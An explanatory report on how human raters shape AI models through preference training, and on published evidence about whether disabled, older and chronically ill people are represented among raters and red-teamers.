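# Who rates AI answers in preference training, and whether disabled, older and chronically ill people are left out

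## How human ratings train a model, and how a group's needs can drop out

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude begin as language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. At that stage, a model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later phase called post-training. In part of this phase, companies pay workers to compare answers, check them for harm and try to provoke bad ones, then adjust the model based on the results. Researchers call these workers annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, but a plainer word is raters.

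A model has far fewer raters than users, and training carries the raters' preferences into the model. If nearly all raters read by sight, work quickly and are in good health, the model may come to favour answers that suit people like them. Disabled, older and chronically ill users sometimes need a different layout, a slower pace or advice that allows for a medical condition. Whether training gives these needs too little weight depends on who the raters are and on several steps between their choices and the finished model.

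### From one choice to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a prompt, such as a request for the morning trains from Leeds to York. The model produces two answers, one giving the times in a table and the other giving them in sentences. A rater chooses the better one, and the choice goes into a dataset as a preference comparison.

Raters can often indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes an eight-point scale used in early work at Anthropic, but adds that such projects train only on which answer the rater preferred. If one answer contains a table, a sighted rater who finds it slightly neater and a blind rater who cannot understand it therefore each contribute one choice, and both choices count equally.

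The developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Only the gap between them matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Suppose the reward model gives the table 1.2 and the sentences 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a rater picks the table. Training compares this prediction with the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picked the table and 1.31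 if the rater picked the sentences. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. If it used only this pair, and 73 of every 100 raters picked the table, the gap would end up at about 1.

The other 27 affect only the size of the gap between the reward model's two numbers. Those numbers are the same whether the 27 chose on a whim or were the blind people in the pool, who chose sentences every time.

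In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, with no raters involved. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. If raters moderately prefer tables, the chatbot can end up using them habitually, because the algorithm is designed to raise the score, not to preserve a 73-to-27 mixture. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they still pool the raters' choices.

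Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that an organisation that builds an application this way is accountable for whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. They also observe that developers had rarely released or rigorously tested their reward models, although the finished chatbots receive plenty of scrutiny.

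### Red-teamers, AI judges and written rules

Comparisons of everyday answers seldom show how a model behaves under pressure, so developers also use red-teamers, people who try to make the model produce something harmful or faulty. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, workers steered conversations towards harm and marked which of two replies was worse. Reversing each mark gives an ordinary preference comparison that favours the safer reply, which can be used in training. Developers can also add prompts that expose faults to the tests for the next version. Both uses cover only what the red-teamers think to try. Somebody who has never taken insulin may not think to ask about a missed dose, and a confident wrong answer to that question could do serious harm.

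AI models now do some of the rating. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a written principle and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then uses that choice as it would a person's. Developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that an AI grader checks one by one. They use AI raters partly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison at a dollar or more, and that of an AI judgement at less than a cent.

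Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but more biased. For a small group, bias is more worrying than noise because collecting more of the same data will not average it away. But even human ratings that accurately reflect what the raters prefer can be a poor guide to what people who weren't among the raters would have preferred.

Written rules of behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, supply another part of the signal. Guo and Wolfe (2026) explain in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Spec sets defaults for style and personality as well as for risky topics, and that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems towards it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 2026, regroups the guidance around five values, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its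 AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the style rules have gone. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. That could help a blind user who has once asked for answers in sentences. For a user who has not asked, the layout still depends on defaults from training, and ratings may matter more for those defaults now that there are fewer written rules about style.

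Outsiders can be fairly confident that human raters still matter, but the latest documents don't show how much. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report released with the models, Anthropic writes that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that post-training aims at the values in the constitution. Its account of training data and crowd workers gives no proportions. In an edition dated 29 November 2026, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is unknown, but that human data has not gone away and companies regard it as a competitive advantage.

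The question of who is represented also applies when an AI judges the answers. Someone chose the principles it follows, and how it interprets a word like "helpful" comes from the text and earlier feedback it was trained on.

### Five ways to lose a need

A need can drop out of this process at several points, and a fix at one point may not help at another. The people in the following cases are invented.

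The simplest possibility is that nobody from the group is among the raters. For example, a labelling site might show two answers in side-by-side panes that a screen reader, software that reads on-screen text aloud, cannot navigate. Blind applicants would then fail the qualifying test, and the dataset would contain no comparisons from people who listen to answers. Recruiting blind raters would help only if the site were also fixed.

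In other cases, disabled, older or chronically ill people are among the raters, but nobody records it. For example, a rater with chronic fatigue syndrome might consistently pick answers that put the one necessary action in the first line. Her choices enter the dataset under an identification number, with no field for health. They still influence the reward model, so training has not lost the need altogether. But nobody can measure how well the model serves people like her, or give their choices more weight. The information may be missing for good reasons, since health data is sensitive and a worker may fear losing work if she discloses her condition.

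Blind raters can be outvoted even when the dataset identifies them. A blind user may want the train table read out as sentences, and blind raters in the pool will choose that version, but most raters can see and like tables. Each answer gets a single score, regardless of who is asking, and that score follows the majority. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters who are too alike will gear a model to their own expectations. The train table shows that a mixed group does not remove this danger if one score has to serve everyone. Blind users also differ among themselves, and some would prefer a properly coded table, which a screen reader can move through cell by cell.

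Some needs never come up in the prompts that raters see. An 80-year-old man with a tremor might want to stop his phone from registering every touch twice. If the prompts are all coding problems, essays and trivia, no rater of any age or condition will judge an answer relevant to his problem. Lambert notes that the choice of prompts determines the range of topics in post-training. The reward model will still score answers to the man's question, but it will do so by extrapolating from prompts unlike his. Even if his question is included, a rater can only pick the better of two answers. If both tell him to tap a tiny icon, the rater can't choose the answer he needs.

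Rating instructions can also keep a need out of the data. For example, a rater with memory problems after a brain injury may find it useful when each step of a recipe repeats the one before, but her guidelines may require her to mark down repetition. If she follows them, the data will record the opposite of her preference, and if she doesn't, quality checks may remove her. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, applied a soft cut-off to raters who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. InstructGPT's raters also had to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that such vague wording leaves open whose standard applies. A disabled rater would have to guess whether "helpful" meant helpful to her or to a typical customer, and recruiting more disabled raters would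 not resolve that ambiguity.

### Disability, chronic illness and old age

The number of disabled people counted in a pool of raters depends heavily on the question they are asked. One widely used set of questions is the short set of the Washington Group on Disability Statistics, a body the United Nations set up to make national figures comparable. It covers six functions: seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, self-care, and communicating. People answer on a four-step scale from no difficulty to "cannot do at all", and the standard count includes only those who report at least a lot of difficulty with one or more functions. The questions on seeing and hearing allow for glasses and hearing aids. The short set leaves out anxiety and depression, though a longer version adds them, so a person with severe anxiety is counted only if they report enough difficulty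 with one of the six functions, most likely concentrating.

A broad question asks instead whether someone has any long-term physical or mental health condition or disability. It directly covers anxiety and depression, and often sets no minimum severity. In a pool of 100 raters, five might have a lot of difficulty seeing, hearing or walking, while another 15 have anxiety or depression but report no more than some difficulty with any of the six functions. The short list would give a disability rate of 5%, and the broad question 20%. Both rates are correct, but a high rate on the broad question doesn't show that the pool includes anyone who uses a screen reader.

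Chronic illness usually means a condition that lasts a year or more and needs continuing treatment or limits what a person can do. It overlaps with disability, but the two are not the same. Someone with well-controlled high blood pressure is chronically ill but may have no functional difficulty, and someone born deaf may not be ill. Multiple sclerosis is often both, and British equality law treats it as a disability from diagnosis, which may be well before it would show up on a list of functional difficulties.

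Disability and chronic illness both overlap with old age. Trouble with sight, hearing, movement and memory becomes more common with age, but many people over 65 report none, and some who have it put it down to age and would not call themselves disabled. Older users can also differ from younger ones in ways that have little to do with health, such as how long they have used a smartphone. A figure for raters over 65 therefore cannot replace a figure on disability, and a young pool with a high disability rate may still include almost nobody with the conditions common in later life.

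### What raters are for

Whether it is a fault for one of these groups to be missing depends on what a developer wants from raters, and Coyne complains that developers rarely spell this out. Coyne separates three accounts of the raters' role: extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension account, raters apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. InstructGPT's researchers acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences". The right raters are then people who can reproduce the designers' verdicts, and the designers may overrule or drop anyone whose ratings differ. Coyne concludes that worries about a representative pool are misplaced here. However, if the designers want the model to follow what its users find helpful, they need raters who can show them what that is. This arguably applies to any company that sets out to serve the general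 public.

On the evidence account, ratings give designers information they lack. To learn what a community prefers, designers need a pool in rough proportion to the community, and they should keep the spread of opinion instead of reducing it to a majority verdict. To learn whether an answer will harm someone, proportion matters less than having people who are placed to notice. A handful of blind raters could establish that a layout fails, whatever their share of the users. Coyne appeals here to standpoint epistemology, the view that social position affects what a person can readily see. González Barman and colleagues defend a similar position with a case from primatology, where explanations of social hierarchy centred on males until more women entered the field and drew attention to the active role of females. This analogy does not establish that disabled raters judge chatbot answers differently,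 but it gives a reason to expect that a wheelchair user will catch a flaw in travel advice that others miss.

On the authority account, raters' choices count because of who the raters are. They form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", a random and representative sample of the public whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. Fairness requires that the pool include disabled and older people, and a group too small to gain a place by numbers may still have a claim to some influence. Removing raters because they disagree with the designers, or with each other, makes no sense on this view. An obvious objection is that a legislature shouldn't consist of paid workers whom a company recruits, instructs and can dismiss. Coyne replies that a developer could keep its distance from raters, as governments do from the independent agencies they create. Anthropic mentions no such arrangement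 in its short description of its crowd workers. Coyne also warns that a developer that screens raters for agreement and then presents the results as the public's judgement shifts responsibility for harm onto people who never had the power to decide.

Coyne proposes splitting up the task by letting designers decide matters of style, collecting evidence on accuracy and offensiveness, and seeking binding public input on political controversies. The example of style is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, a choice in which Coyne thinks outsiders have no standing. The proposal runs into difficulty with layout, which also looks like style. For someone who listens to answers, the difference between a table and sentences may decide whether an answer is usable at all, and a blind rater knows something about this that the designers do not. Her choice may be the most informative one in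 the set if the developer treats the comparison as a matter of evidence, but a developer who treats it as a matter of style would average her choice out as a deviation.

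## What developers have published about their raters and red-teamers

Most of what outsiders know about the people who rate chatbots comes from appendix tables in a few research papers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each surveyed some of their workers between 2020 and 2024 and published the results. OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT did not ask about disability. Anthropic and Google asked about it in such different ways that about 8% of workers report a disability in one table and nearly half do in another. The age figures are more consistent, and people over 65 are rare in all of them. Few of the surveys can be linked to the ratings, so it is usually impossible to check whether the disabled people who took part preferred different answers.

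### OpenAI's contractors

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the people labeling the data should include members of the groups a model will affect. They sent their labelers an optional, anonymous survey and promised that the results would not affect hiring or firing. They found a range of ages, ethnicities and nationalities, though the labelers were more likely to be White and American.

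*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT team of about 40 contractors from the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Only 19 answered the survey. The published percentages correspond to five respondents aged 18 to 24, nine aged 25 to 34, two aged 35 to 44, two aged 45 to 54, one aged 55 to 64 and nobody older. About half the team didn't answer, so it may have included older contractors. The published questions cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability or health. US disability statistics would be a poor benchmark for this group because only 17% of respondents were American, while 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi.

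OpenAI wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, but the researchers write that they could not hire by demographic criteria for legal reasons. Instead, they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and took the answers into account. This selects for knowledge of a group rather than membership in it, so an applicant who can spot an insult to deaf people need not be deaf. The question is also limited to sensitive speech, so it would not find people who know when an answer is hard to use.

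The instructions also limited what a disabled contractor could contribute. Labelers had to judge answers by what the prompt's writer seemed to want, not by their own needs. For the final evaluations, they were also instructed to value answers that did not ramble or repeat information from the question.

To test whether reward models could predict the choices of new labelers, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group they had not seen, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data. The small drop is good evidence that the reward models had not merely learned the quirks of individuals. But all the labelers had come through the same two companies and the same screening test, so the experiment could not reveal a preference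 that the whole team lacked. The researchers call the team clearly unrepresentative of the people who would use the language models, and they suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. To do this for disabled people, OpenAI would have needed to ask labelers about disability and keep their answers linked to their ratings.

### Anthropic's red team and its select workers

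For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 workers in the United States and asked them for demographic information. It found 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the workers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from a chatbot. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so workers used their own judgement when marking the worse of two replies. Anthropic then used the comparisons from attacks on one of the largest models to train a harmlessness model, a reward model for safety.

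Of the 324 people, 115 (35%) answered the demographic survey. Of those, 106 (92%) reported no disability. Four reported difficulty with mobility, one with vision, one with cognition and one with self-care. Two chose "other", and nobody reported difficulty hearing. Sixteen respondents were aged 55 to 64, and two were 65 or over.

About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects them. Even if every red-teamer had answered the survey, it would have described the whole group rather than those 50. The survey results don't show how many of the 50 responded. The two respondents over 65 may each have contributed hundreds of attacks or a single batch of five.

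Anthropic's released data come close to settling this. Each attack is labelled with an arbitrary number for the worker who made it, so a researcher can compare one person's attacks with those of others. But the survey was anonymous, and Ganguli and colleagues explain in a footnote that they cannot examine whether workers' demographic traits affected the type or success of their attacks. A researcher could not tell, for example, whether a worker who attacks in an unusual way is blind.

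A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), reports results for the same 115 people and for 28 "select" workers from a group of around 30. The select workers regularly received high-priority tasks, while the general group mostly did red-teaming on a looser schedule. The select group may have mattered more, because it probably supplied much of the comparison data on everyday helpfulness. None of the 28 was 55 or older. Twenty-five reported no disability, one had difficulty hearing, one difficulty seeing and one difficulty walking.

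Almost all the select workers answered, so the headcount is reliable, but it doesn't show how much of the data each person supplied. Roughly half of the group came from Mechanical Turk, and that half usually supplied 80% to 85% of the weekly comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute this to workers opting in to more tasks and to a pay structure that rewarded quicker conversations. Someone who listens to answers through a screen reader, or who has to stop when fatigue sets in, would probably finish fewer tasks. So even a pool with a fair number of disabled workers could get less than a fair share of its comparisons from them.

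In another respect, Anthropic's arrangement left more room for unusual preferences than OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations, found that agreement was a poor guide to quality, and went ahead without elaborate controls. A worker whose disability led her to choose differently from the others was therefore less likely to seem careless.

### Google's broader questions

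Google had published a similar account of LaMDA, an early dialogue model, in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports the demographics of two groups separately. The first group, made up of employees, volunteers and crowdworkers, talked with the model, sometimes to provoke unsafe replies. In this group, 12% reported a disability and nobody was 65 or over. The second group was 116 US crowdworkers who judged whether replies were safe. Three of them assessed each reply, and Google used their labels to train and evaluate the model. In this group, 15% reported a disability, 7% preferred not to say and 4% were 65 or over.

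Google's list of disabilities was longer than Anthropic's. It included mental health and a category labelled "medical", the closest any of these developers came to asking about chronic illness. But the tables give only vision its own row, at 2% of the safety raters, and combine the other conditions into one percentage, so readers cannot tell whether the 15% includes anyone with diabetes or chronic pain. Google had promised to keep participants' survey answers separate from what they said to the chatbot, which protected them but also ruled out comparing the labels of disabled and non-disabled raters.

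For Google DeepMind's *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 US residents. Of these, 225 attacked a chatbot and 286 judged the results, with many doing both. Only 45.7% reported no disability. Anxiety was the most common specific condition (32.6%), followed by depression (16.3%), difficulty with cognition (16.0%) and difficulty with vision (12.5%). Fewer reported difficulty with mobility (8.6%) or hearing (2.9%). But only three participants (1.0%) were 65 or over.

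| Survey | Pool | Answered | Aged 55–64 / 65+ | Reported no disability | Illness or mental health listed | Answers linked to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | About 40 | 19 | 5.3% / 0% | Not asked | No | No |
| Anthropic red team (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 | 115 | 13.9% / 1.7% | 92% | No | No |
| Anthropic select workers (Bai and colleagues) | About 30 | 28 | 0% / 0% | 89% | No | No |
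| LaMDA conversations (Thoppilan and colleagues) | 106 volunteers, 20 crowdworkers | 86% of volunteers | 4% / 0% | 85% | Both | No |
| LaMDA safety labels (Thoppilan and colleagues) | 116 | Not stated separately | 11% / 4% | 78% | Both | No |
| STAR (Weidinger and colleagues) | 313 | About 280 | 2.9% / 1.0% | 45.7% | Mental health only | Yes, for assigning tasks by gender and ethnicity |

People aged 65 and over make up more than a fifth of American adults, but at most 4% of any pool in the table. The surveys are small and many workers didn't answer, but three companies that recruited in different ways got much the same result. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, because a question about age leaves little room for interpretation.

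### Why one pool reports 8% and another nearly half

A much larger share of participants reported a disability in STAR than in Anthropic's survey of its red team. In STAR, 45.7% of participants reported no disability, and the status of another 10.5% is unknown. The remaining participants, about 137 people, reported at least one condition, which is 49% of those whose status is known. In Anthropic's survey, nine out of 115 people did.

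Much of the gap probably comes from which conditions each one counted. Anthropic used the US census categories, which cover everyday functions such as seeing and walking, while STAR also counted anxiety and depression. About 115 of the 137 in STAR fall under its general heading for mental conditions.

Mental health can't be the whole explanation. STAR also has a general category for physical or sensory conditions, which includes 21.4% of participants. In Anthropic's survey, six people (5%) reported difficulty with hearing, vision, mobility or self-care. The contrast is sharpest for vision, with one of Anthropic's 115 respondents having difficulty compared with one in eight STAR participants.

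Who counts as having a vision difficulty depends on how the question is worded. The census asks whether a person is blind or has serious difficulty seeing even when wearing glasses. If a form just lists "vision" as an option, anyone who is short-sighted might tick it. Weidinger and colleagues publish their categories but not the wording of the question, so STAR's 39 people with a vision difficulty might include many screen-reader users or hardly any.

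Official estimates of how common disability is in the United States differ. In its American Community Survey, the Census Bureau asks about difficulty with hearing, seeing, thinking or remembering, walking, self-care, and doing errands alone. It finds a disability in about 13% of the population and roughly one in ten people aged 18 to 64. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks adults nearly the same six questions by telephone, and in 2022 it found a disability in 28.7% of them. The CDC's figure is higher partly because it leaves out children. Another likely reason is that one member of a household can answer the census survey for everyone, while the CDC's interviewers ask each person about their own difficulties.

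Anthropic's 8% is a little below the Census Bureau's rate for working-age people, but not unusually so. If the 115 respondents had been a random sample of a larger pool, 8% would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 14%. They were not a random sample, and workers with a condition may have been either more or less willing to answer than others. Anthropic's published figure of "92% reporting no disability" is therefore weak evidence that disabled people of working age were missing. The shortfall looks much larger against the CDC's figure.

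Cognitive difficulty was about as common among STAR participants (16.0%) as among all US adults in CDC data (about 14%), and so was difficulty with self-care (3.8% against just under 4%). Fewer STAR participants had difficulty walking (8.6% against about 12%) or hearing (2.9% against about 6%), as expected in a group with so few older people. Difficulty seeing should also have been less common, but STAR's rate was 12.5%, more than twice the national rate of about 5.5%. The most likely explanation is that many of these participants wear glasses and see well with them. STAR's overall rate has no close official counterpart because it combines functional difficulties with anxiety and depression.

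Recruitment could account for some of what remains. STAR aimed for an even spread of participants, particularly by gender and ethnicity, and treated experience of belonging to a group as a form of expertise. A project of that kind may attract people who think of themselves as disabled, or make them more willing to say so, while someone doing piecework for a company she knows little about has less reason to disclose anything. Half of the participants were under 35 and 56% were women, and both groups report more anxiety in US health surveys.

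STAR also does not show that disabled people's preferences have reached a reward model. It was a testing exercise in which some participants tried to make a chatbot break a content rule and others judged whether it had. Its 8,360 conversations do not include the choices between two answers that a preference dataset would contain. The project had members of a group judge some of the conversations about that group, but it matched them only by gender and ethnicity. Weidinger and colleagues write that ideally the targets would have included disability and age, but that more complicated instructions would have overburdened the red-teamers. So the pool with the highest recorded rate of disability was not systematically assigned to look for harm to disabled people.

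### What research datasets record

Researchers who build open datasets tend to keep the link that developers break. Their usual omission is the question about disability.

PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), is the best known of these. It contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who each held live conversations with several chatbots and scored the answers. They first completed a survey on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status and command of English, and an identifier links each rating to the rater's survey answers. In Britain and the United States, the researchers also drew samples that matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, which brought in older people, who rarely appear in developers' pools. The survey had no standard question about disability. Participants could describe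 themselves and their values in their own words, and someone may have mentioned an illness, but these free-text answers can't show what share of participants were disabled or ill.

In the DICES dataset, from Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google and elsewhere (2023), many people judged the safety of the same conversations, which makes disagreement between groups easy to see. One part of the dataset had 173 raters and the other had 123. The data include each rater's gender, ethnicity, education and age group, but not disability. The age groups correspond to Generation Z, millennials, and everyone from Generation X upwards. They are nearly useless for studying later life, because the oldest group puts people of 45 together with people of 80.

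Community Alignment is a larger and more recent dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India compared chatbot answers, typically 67 times each. They worked for a labelling company at rates from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, they were told to follow their own opinion instead of an outside standard, so a blind participant who preferred sentences to a table could choose the sentences. The released data list participants' age, gender, education, ethnicity, political views and country, but have no field for disability. If one in ten participants had a disability, nobody could tell from these data which comparisons were theirs, though there would be about 24,000 of them.

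*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, on what someone should do in various everyday situations. Ten people judged each situation. The rate at which raters favoured actions showing a particular trait was consistent across nationality, age and gender, which suggests that these preferences do not depend much on those characteristics. The researchers recorded no other characteristics, so even a large difference between people with and without a chronic illness could have gone undetected.

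It is not hard to ask raters whether they are disabled. *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a small study of how people's backgrounds affect their ratings, recorded this for its 30 participants from the recruitment site Prolific, and nine were disabled. The sample is too small to estimate the disability rate among Prolific participants, and a single yes-or-no category cannot separate depression from deafness. The category would at least let a researcher check whether disabled and non-disabled participants' ratings differed.

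*HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, reports that 88.95% of its annotators were between 18 and 40, and lists familiarity with current fashion trends as one advantage of this young pool. That may be a defensible reason for choosing people to rate fashion pictures, but it would be a poor one for choosing people to judge whether instructions for a blood-pressure monitor are clear.

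Older kinds of language data have similar gaps. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of datasets for detecting hate speech, found that 78, more than half, reported no annotator demographics. Thirty-three reported age and 33 reported gender. The review also counts datasets that recorded language, education, sexual orientation and political leaning, but has no count for disability. Insults about disability are a familiar form of hate speech, so irrelevance is unlikely to explain the omission.

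### What developers disclose now

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives no ages, disability figures or pool size for its crowd workers, so it contains less on this subject than Anthropic's 2022 papers. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among its sources of training data but does not describe the trainers. Neither document shows whether any rater was over 65.

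The people giving feedback may well have become more varied since 2022. González Barman and colleagues point out that by January 2024 OpenAI's users in 193 countries could send feedback on its answers, which they consider a significant improvement in diversity over 40 contractors. It probably is an improvement in nationality, but the number of countries doesn't indicate how many of those who send feedback are ill or old, and people who find the feedback button hard to reach will click it less often.

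Weidinger and colleagues observed in 2024 that very few reports on red-teaming documented who the annotators were. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 of which used human testers, and found that the testers' instructions were often unavailable. Some teams printed them in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. The review lists thirteen ways in which instructions and their settings vary, and recommends that organisations disclose at least these. One is the testers' expertise, which ranges from no stated requirement to a professional licence. Disability and age are not on the list, so a company could follow the recommendation completely without disclosing anything about either.

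Developers do have a reason to be cautious about publishing details of their raters, since people in a small pool are easy to identify. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, used four annotators to assess 525 pairs of prompts and answers, and a fifth person had to resolve disputes over 143 of them. Knowing which annotators disagreed and why would be very useful, particularly if they had different disabilities, but the researchers withheld the annotations to protect the annotators' privacy.

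The same argument is weaker for a pool of several hundred. A developer could keep the link between survey answers and ratings in-house, restrict access to it, and publish only totals for groups large enough to hide any individual. STAR had about 67 participants with a physical or sensory condition and 27 with difficulty moving around. Without exposing anyone, Google DeepMind could have reported how often each of these groups judged that the chatbot had broken a rule, though it could not have done so for its three participants over 65.

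## What surveys of data workers show about disability, illness and age

Unions, academics and consultants have also surveyed the people who do this work, usually through online networks or the platforms they work on. Most of these surveys cover "data workers", a broader group than raters that includes content moderators and people who label images and sound. The surveys find that a substantial minority have a disability or a long-term illness, and that very few are over 65. None of the surveys links the workers to the chatbots they helped to train.

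### How many report a disability

In the survey with the highest recent figure, 34% of data workers reported a disability. The survey appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises Google's staff and contractors. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Only three out of 42 disabled respondents (7%) had an accommodation at work, such as extra time or adapted software.

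These numbers don't quite match, since 34% of 160 is about 54 people, not 42. Perhaps only about 124 people answered the disability question, or a dozen disabled respondents skipped the one on accommodations. Even if everyone who skipped the disability question had no disability, the 42 would still be 26% of the sample. The 7% is harder to interpret, because some people who work at home with their own equipment may not need an accommodation.

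A bigger uncertainty is how respondents were recruited. The organisers posted the survey on social media and passed it around worker networks, so nobody knows how many people saw it or how those who answered differed from the rest. TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* told readers that the results would support efforts to "build worker power". That probably appealed most to people with a complaint, including disabled workers who keep running out of time.

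Disabled people may also be overrepresented in worker networks. In *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that 59% of disabled workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used online forums to discuss their work, compared with 48% of other workers. If disabled data workers were twice as likely as others to see and complete the 2025 survey, a true rate of about 20% would have produced the survey's 34%.

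A larger survey from the same year sampled workers more carefully but reported no figure for disability. Oxford Economics emailed a random selection of US workers on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, and analysed 914 responses for *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Scale paid for the study and advised on the questions. The published results don't include a response rate, so even this sample may lean towards people who were content with the work or had time to spare.

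The survey question closest to health was about flexible hours. Of the 831 people who said flexibility had drawn them to the work, 13% valued it because it let them take care of their healthcare needs. That is about 108 people, or 12% of the whole sample. Healthcare needs and disability only partly overlap, so this figure can't be used as a disability rate.

Neither survey separates one condition from another. The most detailed breakdown is still Rechkemmer and Yin's October 2020 survey of US workers on Mechanical Turk. It describes an earlier period and a different kind of work, as the disabled respondents' most common tasks were surveys and experiments. Of 1,097 respondents, 181 (16.5%) said they had a disability. They could tick several categories of disability and ticked nearly three on average.

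| Condition | People | Share of the 181 | Share of all 1,097 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, bad nerves or anxiety | 83 | 46% | 7.6% |
| Back or neck problems | 76 | 42% | 6.9% |
| Mental illness, phobias or other nervous disorders | 73 | 40% | 6.7% |
| Arm or hand problems, including arthritis | 58 | 32% | 5.3% |
| Leg or foot problems | 57 | 31% | 5.2% |
| Learning difficulties | 51 | 28% | 4.6% |
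| Chest or breathing problems | 37 | 20% | 3.4% |
| Difficulty hearing | 28 | 15% | 2.6% |
| Difficulty seeing, even with glasses or lenses | 25 | 14% | 2.3% |
| Other | 9 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Preferred not to say | 17 | 9% | 1.5% |

People with difficulty seeing were therefore about 2% of all respondents, far below the 12.5% in Google DeepMind's STAR project. The gap is probably because Rechkemmer and Yin's question excluded difficulty that glasses correct. Some of the 2% will be people who read an enlarged screen and have never used a screen reader. A pool of 40 raters with the same make-up would have about one person with difficulty seeing, and quite possibly nobody who listens to answers.

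Other studies of Mechanical Turk suggest a similar overall rate. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an earlier estimate of 22%. In *Association between mental health symptoms and behavioral performance*, Mills-Finnerty, Staggs and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of 15%, which they say is about half the rate in the general population.

Mechanical Turk workers were healthier than other Americans on some measures and less healthy on others. *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* (Walters, Christakis and Wright, 2018) reports a 2016 survey that asked 984 workers questions from two national health surveys. After adjustment for sex, race, education, income and employment, the workers were more than twice as likely as the national sample to screen positive for depression and a third less likely to rate their health as very good or excellent, but about a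 quarter less likely to have asthma. Only workers under 50 were more likely to screen positive for depression, while those aged 50 and over were less likely to do so than others their age.

Workers knew before they opened this survey that it was about health, which may have attracted people with health problems. But Mills-Finnerty and colleagues also found high levels of depression and anxiety symptoms in samples from 2018 and 2020, especially among younger workers. The pattern is probably real, at least for Mechanical Turk in those years, and it makes the high rate of anxiety among STAR's participants less surprising.

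### Whom the work attracts and whom it keeps out

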